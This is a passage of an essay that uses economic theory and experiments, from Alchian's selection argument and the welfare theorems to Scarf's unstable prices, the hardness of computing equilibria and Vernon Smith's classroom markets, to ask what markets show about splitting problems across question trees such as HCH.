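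Firms do give the question tree some support. Probably nobody at a company with 50,000 employees understands all of its work, and the company runs on a tree of managers who hand out tasks and collect results. Christiano and colleagues chose this comparison, and if Simon is right, hierarchies like this account for more of the economy than markets do. Critics of HCH, however, have used the theory of the firm against it.

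### Profit and loss as a filter

Managers also have to guess, and many of them guess badly. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that an economy can still get sensible results from them. He objected that the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit gives no guidance when the future is uncertain, because each option has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but a risk of ruin, while another has a lower average and little risk, and it makes no sense to ask which one maximises profit.

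Firms that keep making losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to those losses. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

Armen Alchian asks readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually everyone still driving is on that road, and an onlooker might call those drivers wise. If the petrol moves to another road, the drivers stranded there can carry on, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

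The same can happen to methods of production. To put invented figures on another of Alchian's examples, suppose firm A makes a batch of pencils with 10 workers and 5 machines, and firm B uses 6 workers and 10 machines. At $100 a day for a worker and $90 for a machine, the batch costs A $1,450 and B $1,500. If wages then rise to $120, it costs A $1,650 and B $1,620. At a selling price of $1,640, A loses $10 on every batch and B makes $20. Neither owner has changed anything, and both would say so in a survey. But once A has run out of money, the industry uses 6 workers a batch instead of an average of 8. An economist who predicted that higher wages would lead to fewer workers per machine would be right, even though no owner had decided to replace workers with machines.

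Alchian took luck seriously too. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is about √(2/(πn)). After ten years, or about 105 million tosses, roughly 80 of the million pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years roughly 8. Alchian gives slightly higher numbers. A business that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck, and nobody can tell whether it did without knowing how many businesses started.

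Alchian's fuller account includes people who try to learn from the survivors, which would be pointless if survival were only luck. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, often without knowing whether it matters. Profit shows that a firm as a whole did well, but not which of its decisions was responsible. Computer scientists call this the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which contributions caused a success or a failure. Some firms copy badly and stumble on something better. In Alchian's comparison with biology, imitation plays the role of heredity, innovation that of mutation, and profit that of natural selection.

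He had less faith in a single firm's trial and error. It leads to the best method only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and every step on the way is an improvement. Otherwise the firm can get stuck, like a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks that climbs to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach a higher one. In a changing market the firm may not be able to judge its trials, because it can't know whether last year's method would have done worse this year. An economy has a better chance of finding the best method than any one firm in it, because its many firms start from different methods.

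Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to buyers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He tried to derive the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises, without assuming that buyers are rational (Langlois, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, 2009). He relied on the fact that a price change alters what a budget can buy.

Suppose that households with $100 each divide it at random between bread at $2 a loaf and apples at $1 each. On average they buy 25 loaves and 50 apples. Bread then rises to $4, and the government gives every household $50, just enough to keep buying those amounts. Households that still choose at random now spend an average of $75 on bread, which buys 18.75 loaves, a quarter less than before, although none of them has thought about the price. According to a summary on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, the argument allows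 for many other rules of behaviour but concerns the long run, since a household can live beyond its means for a while.

Israel Kirzner, an Austrian-school economist, objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his consumers respond to prices they take as given. When bread runs short, someone has to notice the shortage, see something to gain from it, and raise the price. Becker's result shows that careless buyers can respond sensibly to a price, but not that careless people would arrive at the right one.

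Selection by profit and loss also has demanding requirements. Firms must make many different attempts, because the market can select only from what they try. If all the travellers had left Chicago by the same road, they would probably all have run out of petrol. Firms must also bear their own losses. A firm whose government rescues it after every bad year keeps using labour and materials that others could use better, and some designers of markets for software agents have introduced bankruptcy for much the same reason. Finally, the survivors must keep doing what worked, or at least last long enough for others to copy it.

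Even when all this holds, the most efficient firms may not win. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) reviews models in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. If prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, those that maximise profit grow fastest and come to dominate. But real prices change as firms grow. A method that is cheap while few firms use it may become expensive once many of them bid for the same input, so the ranking of firms can keep changing, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. The paper also describes a model in which owners aim for the highest expected payout and leave only a limited reserve in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive in that model follow a different rule. According to Naidu, Simon thought selection pressure on firms was weak anyway.

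### How many firms come and go

People start many new businesses every year. The EU had more than 33 million active businesses in 2023, and Euronews (2025) reports from official data that 3.5 million (10.5 per cent) opened that year and 2.8 million (8.5 per cent) closed. British rates for 2024 were similar, at 11.1 and 9.8 per cent according to the Office for National Statistics. Business Quarter reports that 326,000 British businesses opened in 2025 and 271,000 closed, the lowest closure rate since 2006. Not all of these closures are bankruptcies, since some owners retire or find something better to do.

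Firms are most likely to close when they are new. The Croatian Bureau of Statistics found that 82 per cent of Croatian firms founded in 2019 were still active after one year and 49 per cent after five. In the first year 18 per cent closed, but in the fifth only about 9 per cent of the remaining firms did. Firms may get better with experience, or the weak ones may close early, and these figures fit both explanations. The 2019 firms also spent their first year in 2020, when the pandemic made conditions worse for new firms. Of the firms founded in 2020, 89 per cent survived their first year.

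In any one quarter, most job gains and losses happen at businesses that stay open. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) covers 9.5 million private workplaces in the United States. In the first quarter of 2026, growing and newly opened workplaces added 7.4 million jobs, while shrinking and closing ones cut 7.3 million, for a net gain of 88,000. Workplaces that were open throughout the quarter accounted for about four fifths of both the gains and the losses. This understates the contribution of new workplaces, because a shop that opens in March and doubles its staff in June counts as an existing workplace by then. The figures also cover workplaces rather than firms, so a bank that closes one branch and enlarges another adds to both totals. They don't show whether jobs move to more productive employers.

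### An economy of newcomers

A firm is usually a *persistent agent*, a participant that lasts through many rounds and keeps its memory, wealth and reputation. To see why this matters, suppose ten firms make pencil leads by firing graphite and clay in a kiln. The kiln has ten settings, and nobody knows which one makes leads that don't crumble. In the first season the firms choose at random, and on average one of them gets it right. A firm that stays in business and keeps records can rule out a setting each season, so it will find the right one by the tenth season at the latest, and sooner if it can copy a rival. Now suppose ten newcomers replace the firms after every season, with no records and nobody to copy. On average only one of them will get it right each season, even after a hundred seasons.

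If graphite became scarce, the newcomers would still pay more for it and use less, so prices would work in that sense. But the market could clear every season without the pencil leads ever improving.

It might not even survive, because the newcomers have no reputation. Suppose a sound lead is worth 50 cents to a buyer, a crumbling one is worth nothing, and the two look the same in the shop. When firms last, buyers can return to a maker whose leads held up, and that maker can charge up to 50 cents. When every maker is new, a buyer has one chance in ten of getting a sound lead and should pay no more than 5 cents. If leads cost 10 cents to make, no maker can cover its costs, including the firm that happened to find the right setting.

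Wealth from past successes also gives a participant more influence over prices, an effect Blume and Easley describe among investors. In a simple version with invented numbers, two traders bet every day on whether a kiln will produce a sound batch. A puts the chance at 70 per cent and B at 50, and each divides all their money between "yes" and "no" tickets in those proportions. If they start with equal sums, a "yes" ticket that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the average of their two opinions. If A is right and 70 of the first 100 batches are sound, A ends up with more than 99.9 per cent of the money and the ticket costs almost exactly 70 cents, even though A has not persuaded B. But if two newcomers with the same opinions and equal sums took over every morning, the price would still be 60 cents on day 100.

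Like these newcomers, the workers in Ought's question tree have no earned wealth or reputation. They do have one advantage over the newcomers, since each is a copy of a person with years of experience, and in iterated amplification the model X keeps some of what it learns from one round of training to the next.

Long memory also has a drawback. If the kiln owners start buying a different clay, the right setting may be one they all ruled out years ago, and the first to try it may be a newcomer who never heard that it doesn't work. Real economies have both established firms and newcomers. In the EU in 2023, more than nine in ten businesses carried on, and one in ten was new.

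## Prices as a way to divide a problem, and where they fail, 1954 onwards

The tin and gas examples are simple because only one price changes at a time. In a whole economy every price affects the others, and it isn't obvious that any set of prices would make everyone's plans compatible. In 1954 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that such prices exist under certain assumptions. They used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a solution exists without giving a practical way to find it.

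### What the welfare theorems prove

In the Arrow–Debreu model, consumers own goods and shares in firms, and each firm chooses from a list of production plans. Everyone sees one price for each good and treats it as fixed. Firms pick the plan with the highest profit, and consumers pick the best bundle they can afford. A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which these separate choices leave no good in short supply.

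By the first *welfare theorem*, such an equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no rearrangement would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. To see why, suppose a rearrangement helped Ann and hurt nobody. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than what they spend now, so the new bundles would cost more in total than everyone's combined income. But firms already earn as much as they can at these prices, so no production plan could supply goods worth that much. By the second welfare theorem, any Pareto efficient arrangement can be an equilibrium if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way.

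Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, since an economy in which one person owns everything can meet it. The theorems' conditions, however, are demanding. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart, at NASA, reviewed them in *Applicability of Markets to Global Scheduling in Grids* (2003) because other researchers wanted to use markets to schedule jobs on shared computers. No trader may be large enough to influence prices. Nobody's production or consumption may affect others directly, which rules out pollution. Buyers must be able to tell good quality from bad, and every good that matters needs a market with a public price. Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually also require *convexity*, roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that firms gain no advantage from size. Computing resources often come in whole units, so they fail this last condition. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart thought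 that the theorems give no reason to expect markets to schedule computers well, though they did not conclude that markets do it badly. They also thought that nobody can judge a schedule without first saying what it is for.

The model requires a market for every good, and it treats the same product as a different good if the place, date or circumstances of delivery differ. Gas delivered in Berlin in January if Russia has closed the pipeline is a different good from the same gas if the pipeline is open. With 100 products, 50 places, 365 delivery dates and 1,000 possible circumstances, there would be about 1.8 billion markets. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness* suggests that this replaces Hayek's problem of one planner who cannot gather all the knowledge with the problem of many traders who cannot afford to take part in all the markets.

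Increasing returns to scale are a more serious problem for anyone looking to markets for lessons on dividing work. Adam Smith praised both the division of labour in a pin factory and the invisible hand, but Heal, in *The Economics of Increasing Returns*, calls it an error to treat the two as parts of one story. Suppose a pin-making line costs $1,000 a day to run and each extra pin costs a cent. In a competitive equilibrium the price would be one cent, because any firm that took a higher price as given would want to make more pins. At one cent, no firm would recover its $1,000. According to Heal, an economy can have these gains from specialisation or the efficiency that the first theorem guarantees, but not both. Real pin makers charge more than a cent and stay in business, so the theorem does not apply to them.

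### Sharing eight machine hours

Around 1960, mathematicians began to use prices inside calculations where nobody buys anything. For example, a company might have two divisions that share one machine, which runs for 8 hours a day. Division A gains 12*a* − *a*² thousand dollars from *a* hours, and division B gains 8*b* − *b*²/2 thousand dollars from *b* hours. Each division knows only its own formula. Head office wants the largest total gain.

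Head office announces a price of p per hour and asks how many hours each division would want if it had to pay. A wants more time until the value of a little more, 12 − 2a per hour, falls to p, so it asks for (12 − p)/2 hours. B asks for 8 − p hours. Together they want 14 − 1.5p hours, which equals 8 when p is 4. At that price each division gets 4 hours, and A gains 32 and B gains 24, for a total of 56.

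Head office can find this price without seeing the formulas. It can start at zero and, in each round, raise the price by 0.4 times the excess demand, much as Lange's planning board would have done.

| Price | A asks for | B asks for | Hours over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 3.36 | 4.32 | 4.64 | 0.96 |
| 3.744 | 4.128 | 4.256 | 0.384 |

Every round removes 60 per cent of the remaining error. But if head office multiplies the excess demand by 1.5 instead, the price overshoots, going from 3 to 5.25, then to 2.44, 5.95 and 1.56, in ever larger swings. If the price can't fall below zero, it eventually jumps between 0 and 9 for ever, with the divisions asking for 14 hours in one round and an hour and a half in the next. Any multiplier below 4/3 eventually brings the price to 4, and 2/3 would have taken it there from 0 in a single step. Both of these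 multipliers depend on how strongly the two divisions together respond to the price, which nobody in the company knows at the start.

The price of 4 also proves that this split of the hours is the best one. After paying 4 an hour, A cannot end up with more than 32 − 16 = 16, and B cannot end up with more than 24 − 16 = 8. So under any split, their combined gain before payment can't exceed 16 + 8 = 24 plus 4 for every hour used, which for all 8 hours is 24 + 32 = 56. Each division can check its own limit without knowing anything about the other. Prices like this are called *supporting prices*, at which each participant, choosing for itself, picks its part of the best overall allocation. The example is good evidence for the weak version of the argument from markets, since the company can be certain that 56 is the maximum although nobody in it knows both formulas.

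Head office still had to set up the problem. It decided that a dollar gained by A counts the same as a dollar gained by B, that the divisions shared only the machine, and that the machine was available for 8 hours. If A's work also made dust that ruined some of B's output, the price would still settle at 4 and each division would still be satisfied with its own choice, but the plan would be wrong. In a market, nobody writes down an objective. People bid for what they want, and those with more money have more influence on the result. The workers in a question tree have no bidding to take the place of a written objective, so whoever splits a question has to decide what the parts share and how much each one counts.

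George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published the best-known method of this kind in 1960. It deals with *linear programs*, where gains and resource use are proportional to quantities. In these problems, prices alone can fail to pick out the best plan. Suppose 8 hours are available, A gains 6 for each hour and B gains 4, and neither can use more than 6 hours. The best plan gives A 6 hours and B 2. If the price is just under 4, B asks for 6 hours. If it is just over 4, B asks for none, and at exactly 4, any amount up to 6 hours is equally good for B. One of the users of tin was in the same position. In the Dantzig–Wolfe method, the centre keeps all the proposals it has received and finds the best mixture of them, which for B is two thirds of "no hours" and one third of "6 hours". It works out new prices from the mixture and asks for new proposals. When no new proposal would improve the total, the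 centre stops and dictates the final plan to the divisions.

János Kornai and Tamás Lipták, who worked on national planning in Hungary, reversed the exchange in 1965. In their method the centre hands out quantities, and the sectors report what one more unit would be worth to them. For the original machine, the centre might start by giving A 2 hours and B 6. A reports that more time would be worth 8 an hour and B reports 2, so the centre moves an hour to A. A then reports 6 and B reports 3, so the centre moves another hour, after which both report 4. The total gain rises from 50 to 54.5 and then 56. The company could stop at any point with a plan that fits into the day, whereas the price method begins with requests for 14 hours.

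*Dual decomposition* means splitting a problem by pricing whatever its parts share. Engineers use it, for example, to divide capacity in communication networks. It works well when the parts are linked only by a few shared limits and each part gains less and less from every extra unit.

### How few numbers it takes

The proofs that Albrecht cited in favour of markets come from work that turned Hayek's idea about prices into theorems about the size of messages. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, trace this work from Leonid Hurwicz through Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter to James Jordan. The theorists imagine an announcer who already knows the answer and has to convince everybody else. The announcer might say "the price is 4 and each of you gets 4 hours". Each participant checks this against what they privately know and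 accepts or rejects it. Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter proved that in economies with divisible goods and convex preferences, no procedure can confirm an efficient allocation with fewer numbers than prices need. Jordan added that only the price system achieves this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than without trade.

Someone could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536, and claim to have sent half as many. But a small error in the packed number can become a large error in one of the originals. The theorems exclude this trick by covering only procedures in which small errors do little damage.

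Nisan and Segal proved that people can't avoid prices altogether by talking in some cleverer way. Any conversation that always ends with the best allocation also reveals supporting prices, even if nobody mentions a price. Suppose that A and B talk for a while and agree on 4 hours each. An outsider who listened can list all the formulas that would have led A to say the same things, and can do the same for B. The conversation would have ended the same way for every pairing of a formula from A's list with one from B's, so the agreed split must be the best one for every pairing. If the split changed to 5 hours for A and 3 for B, the most that A could gain under any formula on its list therefore can't exceed the least that B could lose under any formula on B's. Any number between those two amounts works as a price for the extra hour, and the outsider can find such a price for every possible split.

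This holds even if everybody is honest and shares the same goal. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of one person who answer questions for each other have no reason to lie. But if the copies are working out how best to divide something up, honesty doesn't reduce how much they have to communicate, which depends on how many prices it takes to support the answer.

### Goods that are worth more together

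One price per good is not always enough to support the best allocation. Suppose a seller has two items, A and B. The first buyer values the pair at 10 and either item alone at nothing. The second values either item at 7 and wants only one. The best allocation gives both items to the first buyer, because 10 is more than 7. But the second buyer will want an item unless each costs at least 7. The pair then costs at least 14, which the first buyer will not pay, so no prices for A and B support the best allocation.

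The trouble comes from *complements*, items worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Adjusting prices by trial and error does not help. If both prices rise together from zero, the first buyer drops out when they pass 5, and the second takes one item. The other item stays unsold, so its price falls until the second buyer has switched to it and the pair is cheap enough for the first buyer to return. The prices then start rising again.

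A seller could solve the problem by setting prices for bundles and letting them differ between buyers. For example, the seller could charge the first buyer 9 for the pair and nothing for a single item, and charge the second buyer 7 for anything. The first buyer gains by paying 9 for a pair worth 10, the second has nothing to gain by buying, and no other sale at these prices would earn the seller more than 9. But the number of bundles roughly doubles with each additional item. Two items make 3 bundles, 10 make 1,023, and 30 make more than a billion. Nisan and Segal proved that when values can take any form, any procedure that always finds the best allocation between two buyers needs at least as much communication as one of them would need to describe the value of every bundle.

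Even an approximate answer can require a lot of communication. With two bidders, a seller can always achieve at least half of the possible value by auctioning everything as a single lot to the higher bidder. By Nisan and Segal's bound, guaranteeing more than half for 30 items takes at least 155 million bits in the worst case. For some random distributions of the buyers' values, the average communication needed also grows exponentially with the number of items, though Nisan and Segal do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

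The communication needed falls dramatically when the goods are *substitutes*, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another. One price per item then supports the best allocation, and participants can find it with a moderate amount of communication. In an intermediate case, each extra item is worth less to a buyer the more they already have. Finding the best allocation still takes exponentially many messages, but a simple procedure that offers each item in turn to whoever currently values it most achieves at least half the maximum total value. If the items are all identical, participants can get as close to the best allocation as they like with very little communication.

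Prices can also work better in a larger market. Suppose there are two A items, two B items and two buyers of each kind. At a price of 5 per item, both single-item buyers buy one item each, and one of the pair buyers buys a pair. The other pair buyer is equally happy without one, because a pair costs exactly what it is worth to them. Everything sells, and the total value of 24 is the highest possible. This example is unusually neat, but *Indivisibilities in investment and the role of a capacity market* contains a similar general result. In its model, the mismatch between supply and demand caused by indivisible units has an upper limit that does not grow with the market, so the mismatch shrinks towards zero relative to the market's size.

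Markets for pencils and graphite benefit from this because they have many buyers who want much the same thing, but the pieces of a single hard problem are usually one of a kind. Three steps of a proof may be worth a great deal together and nothing separately, and a spare step has no second buyer. If workers had to decide by price which steps to attempt, they would face the same difficulty as the two buyers with two items.

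### Prices that chase one another

Léon Walras, the French economist who first described a whole economy with equations, argued in 1874 that prices reach equilibrium by *tâtonnement*, or groping, the same trial and error that Lange later wanted his board to use. In the late 1950s, Arrow, Hurwicz and others proved that this works if all goods are substitutes, and some economists hoped that it would always work. Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) then constructed an economy in which prices never reach equilibrium this way.

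The example has three people and three goods. Ann owns one unit of good 1, Bob one unit of good 2 and Carol one unit of good 3. Each wants their own good and the next one along in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, and Carol's next good is good 1. At prices p₁, p₂ and p₃, Ann has p₁ to spend and buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each of the two goods she wants. Only Ann and Carol want good 1, so the excess demand for it is

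p₁/(p₁ + p₂) + p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − 1

and the formulas for the other goods look the same with the numbers moved along. If all three prices are equal, each person keeps half of their own good, swaps the other half, and every market clears.

Now suppose that good 1 costs 2 and the others cost 1. Ann can buy two thirds of a unit of each of her goods, Bob half a unit and Carol a third. The market for good 1 clears, because Ann's two thirds and Carol's third make one unit. But Ann and Bob together want 7/6 units of good 2, and Bob and Carol want only 5/6 of good 3. So the price of good 2 rises, the price of good 3 falls, and the price of good 1 stays the same. Carol is now poorer and Ann has to pay more for good 2, so both want less of good 1 and its price starts to fall. By then good 2 is the expensive one, and the same process repeats, with good 3 rising and good 1 falling.

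Scarf proved that this goes on forever. If each price changes continuously at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. If the prices start at 2, 1 and 1, their squares always add up to 6 and their product is always 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the market can never reach them. If prices move in separate steps, they spiral outwards.

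Scarf called the example extreme, but he also constructed others with smoother preferences and less lopsided ownership, and thought that instability was relatively common. He offered three ways to read the result. Real economies might be unstable like this, which could help to explain booms and recessions. Prices might not adjust by Walras's rule. Or people's tastes might not be complementary in such awkward patterns. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) gave some support to the first reading. It tested Scarf's economy with human traders in a laboratory *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and may accept one another's offers. Average prices converged when the model predicted convergence and circled in the predicted direction when it predicted circles.

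In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved a more general result about rules that assign a shortage or surplus of each good to every list of prices. If such a rule is continuous, depends only on relative prices, and makes the shortages and surpluses cancel out in value, then there is an economy of entirely rational consumers whose combined demand follows it, leaving aside prices close to zero. So assuming that everyone is rational places almost no restriction on how a market as a whole behaves. It may have many equilibria, and its prices may circle or wander. However, the economist is free to choose everybody's tastes and possessions to produce the desired behaviour, so the theorem doesn't show that such economies are common.

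Changing the rule for adjusting prices can help. Kumar and Shubik, in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one rule and unstable under another. Some rules converge in a very wide range of economies, but they need far more information, including how the demand for each good responds to the price of every good. With 1,000 goods, that means measuring a million responses. Carl Simon and Donald Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, showed that no rule that always converges can use much less information. Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, proved that if prices move in steps, any rule using a finite amount of information about excess demand fails in some economy, even with only two goods.

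The theorems about message size count only the information needed to confirm prices, so they leave out this extra information. Whoever has to discover the price of tin needs more information than Hayek's user of tin, who needs only the price.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025). Their rule computes trial prices in the usual way, then adjusts the original prices according to what people would demand at the trial prices. In Scarf's example, the ordinary rule at first leaves the price of good 1, the expensive one, at 2. With a step size of 1, the trial prices are 2, 1.17 and 0.83. Good 1 has a surplus at those prices, so the new rule lowers its price to about 1.93. Small corrections like this make prices spiral inward instead of circling. Goktas and colleagues proved that their method converges in Scarf's economy,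 and in experiments it also converged in economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods. The main guarantee depends on demand not changing too abruptly along the path that prices take, which is hard to check in advance. They also searched for a suitable step size before each run.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Computer scientists have studied whether any method, with or without price adjustment, can find equilibrium prices in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the market. They mostly work with *Fisher markets*, in which buyers spend fixed sums of money on goods in fixed supply.

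Fast algorithms exist for markets where each unit of a good is always worth the same to a given buyer, but the usual price adjustments are slow even there. According to *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (2025), these adjustments never settle exactly and need roughly ten times as many rounds for ten times the accuracy. The paper therefore looks for a faster process.

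A small change makes the problem much harder. If buyers value the first few units of a good more than later ones, finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even when the value of a bundle is still the sum of the values of the goods in it. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, which can be reached by following a trail from a known starting point, but the trail may be exponentially long. Most researchers think there is no general shortcut.

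Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* that a rough equilibrium is often no easier to find. They consider prices acceptable if supply and demand for each good differ by no more than a fixed fraction of the supply. For any fraction below 1/11, or about 9 per cent, finding such prices is still PPAD-complete, and the same holds for markets in which people trade goods they already own. Later work raised the threshold to 1/9.

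Their proof builds a computer out of a market, in which a low price for a good stands for 0, a high price stands for 1, and groups of buyers act as logic gates. A buyer who always purchases some of one good before spending anything on another can work as a NOT gate, because when the first good is cheap, the buyer has money left over to push up the price of the second. Anyone who could quickly find prices that roughly clear such a market could also solve the logic puzzle built into it. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles and the Need for a PCP* (2026) takes up a further relaxation, in which buyers accept bundles that are only close to their best. The hardness results for this case so far depend on an unproved conjecture.

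Finding an equilibrium is harder in markets for work than in markets for goods. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) examines a market in which each worker has to earn a certain sum and picks the chores that are least unpleasant for the money, while payments must be such that every chore gets done. The equivalent problem for goods is easy, but equilibria for chores can lie in separate clusters. The paper proves that finding an exact one is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class within PPAD that also has no known fast algorithm. Approximate equilibria are much easier to find, because the time known methods need grows only as a power of the accuracy.

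If no computer can find equilibrium prices quickly, there is little reason to think that a crowd of traders can. So either real economies are easier than the worst cases, or they are not in equilibrium. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, favoured the first explanation. A bound on the hardest cases does not make a particular problem impossible, and people can exploit its special structure, split it up, sample at random, or use methods others have found. The newer results on approximation weaken this argument somewhat, but they still concern markets designed to be difficult, and nobody has shown that everyday markets have the same structure.

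Rust also describes a case in which dividing a problem makes it harder. Two members of a team each see a signal and must choose an action without talking to each other, and how well the team does depends on both signals and both actions. If each member has 10 possible signals and 10 possible actions, a planner who sees both signals can compare the 100 pairs of actions for each of the 100 pairs of signals, which takes 10,000 comparisons. If the members can't talk, each needs a rule that assigns an action to every signal, and there are 10 billion possible rules for each member. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved in 1985 that this version is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast solution in general. Two workers on separate branches of a question tree are in a similar position when their answers have to fit together and neither can see what the other was asked. Rust thought that complete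 isolation is rare in economies, because everyone at least sees the prices.

### Trading at the wrong prices

Defenders of markets also reply that real trade doesn't wait for an equilibrium. People buy and sell all day at whatever prices they can agree on. DeLong's *Must-read* (2016) reproduces an abstract in which Robert Axtell considers Walras's picture implausible because of the computing it requires. Axtell describes an alternative in which small groups of people meet, trade and move on.

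For example, suppose division A starts with all 8 machine hours and the two divisions bargain over one hour at a time.

| Hour passed to B | Change in A's gain | Change in B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +7.5 |
| Second | +1 | +6.5 |
| Third | −1 | +5.5 |
| Fourth | −3 | +4.5 |
| Fifth | −5 | +3.5 |

A and B will agree to trade the first four hours. The third could sell for anything between 1 and 5.5, and the fourth for anything between 3 and 4.5. They won't trade the fifth, because B would pay at most 3.5 and A would want at least 5. The result is again 4 hours each, even if nobody ever quoted a price of 4. Since every deal increases their combined gain, they can never return to an earlier division of the hours.

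Axtell's abstract describes such processes as always stable but *path-dependent*, meaning that the outcome depends on who meets whom. Different people pay different prices for the same thing, and wealth shifts as they trade. For the four hours in the example, A could receive as little as 4 or as much as 24, even if B never asks to be paid for taking an hour. The amount A receives doesn't affect the final split of hours between two divisions of a company, but it would affect the split among people whose purchases depend on their wealth. So the welfare theorems no longer describe the result, and someone who defends markets in this way can no longer claim that they find the competitive equilibrium.

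Complements cause trouble here too. Suppose a developer needs two neighbouring plots of land, worth 10 to her together and nothing separately. Each plot is worth 4 to its present owner, so a deal among all three would create a gain of 2. But if she buys one plot at a time, she must pay at least 4 for the first, and the second owner can then demand almost 10. She may sensibly refuse to buy either. Traders who accept only immediate improvements can miss a better outcome, like Alchian's grasshopper stuck on a low rock. A contract that takes effect only if both owners sign would solve the problem, provided someone sees that the plots are worth more together.

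Other economists and computer scientists keep the idea of market-clearing prices but let trade continue while prices adjust. Cole, Fleischer and Rastogi (2010) ask why well-functioning markets might stay at or near equilibrium. They study markets that open repeatedly, with warehouses to absorb the mismatch between supply and demand, and identify conditions under which prices converge quickly, even if goods and money come only in whole units. A pencil factory that receives too little graphite on Monday can draw on its stock and order more on Tuesday, so a price that is 5 per cent too low does only a little harm. Markets can manage without exact answers in large part because they tolerate such errors, whereas a problem like 351 × 5019 requires the exact answer.

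Kirman (2016) writes in *Complexity and Economic Policy* that economists have assumed, but never proved in the standard model, that people left to their own devices will organise themselves into a satisfactory state. Anyone who says that markets do tolerably well without equilibrium therefore has to rely on evidence about how traders actually behave.

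## Laboratory markets with traders who know little, 1962 onwards

Economists have collected much of that evidence in classrooms. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin made students buyers or sellers and let them walk around and bargain in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the students captured only a fraction of the possible gains. Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten experiments in which students instead called out their offers to the whole room. They also played several rounds with the same instructions, so they could learn from earlier ones.

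### Private cards and public offers

In a typical session, each buyer gets a card with the most they may pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller gets a card with the least they may accept. Nobody sees anyone else's card. A trader's profit is the difference between the price they trade at and the amount on their card. They trade in a double auction, raising a hand to shout their bids and offers. Two traders who agree on a price drop out for the rest of the period, which lasts five to ten minutes. When the period ends, the market reopens with the same cards.

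Suppose there are four buyers with cards of $100, $80, $60 and $40, and four sellers with cards of $10, $30, $50 and $70. At any price between $50 and $60, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell, so the theory predicts three trades at around $55. The three units are worth $240 to the buyers and cost the sellers $90, which leaves a gain of $150, the largest possible. Economists call the share of this gain that traders capture the market's *efficiency*.

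An extra trade can reduce the total gain. The $40 buyer could buy from the $10 seller for $25, and each would gain $15. The other six traders could also pair off without anyone making a loss, with the $100 buyer dealing with the $70 seller. But the four units would then be worth $280 to their buyers and cost the sellers $160, for a gain of $120 and an efficiency of 80 per cent. None of the eight traders could tell from their own card that there had been one trade too many.

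Smith's first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with cards from $0.75 to $3.25 on each side. The theory predicted six trades at $2.00. Over five periods the average price was $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. In the first period five pairs traded, and all ten people were among those the theory said should trade. Given the values on the cards, they must have captured at least two thirds of the possible gains before they had any experience.

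### First periods and later ones

Other tests started much further from the predicted price.

| Test | Predicted price | Average in first period | Average in last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 (fifth) |
| 4A | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 (fourth) |
| 6A | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 (fourth) |
| 7 | $3.40 | $2.12 | $3.34 (sixth) |
| 10 | $3.40 | $3.17 | $3.38 (third) |

In test 7, a seller with a 20-cent card made the first sale, for 50 cents, to a buyer who could have paid $3.50. That probably seemed a good deal until later sellers got far more, and in the next periods sellers held out for higher prices. Test 10 used the same cards but let everyone trade twice in each period, and prices moved about as far in three periods as they had in six in test 7. So the number of trades people had made or watched seems to have mattered more than the number of periods.

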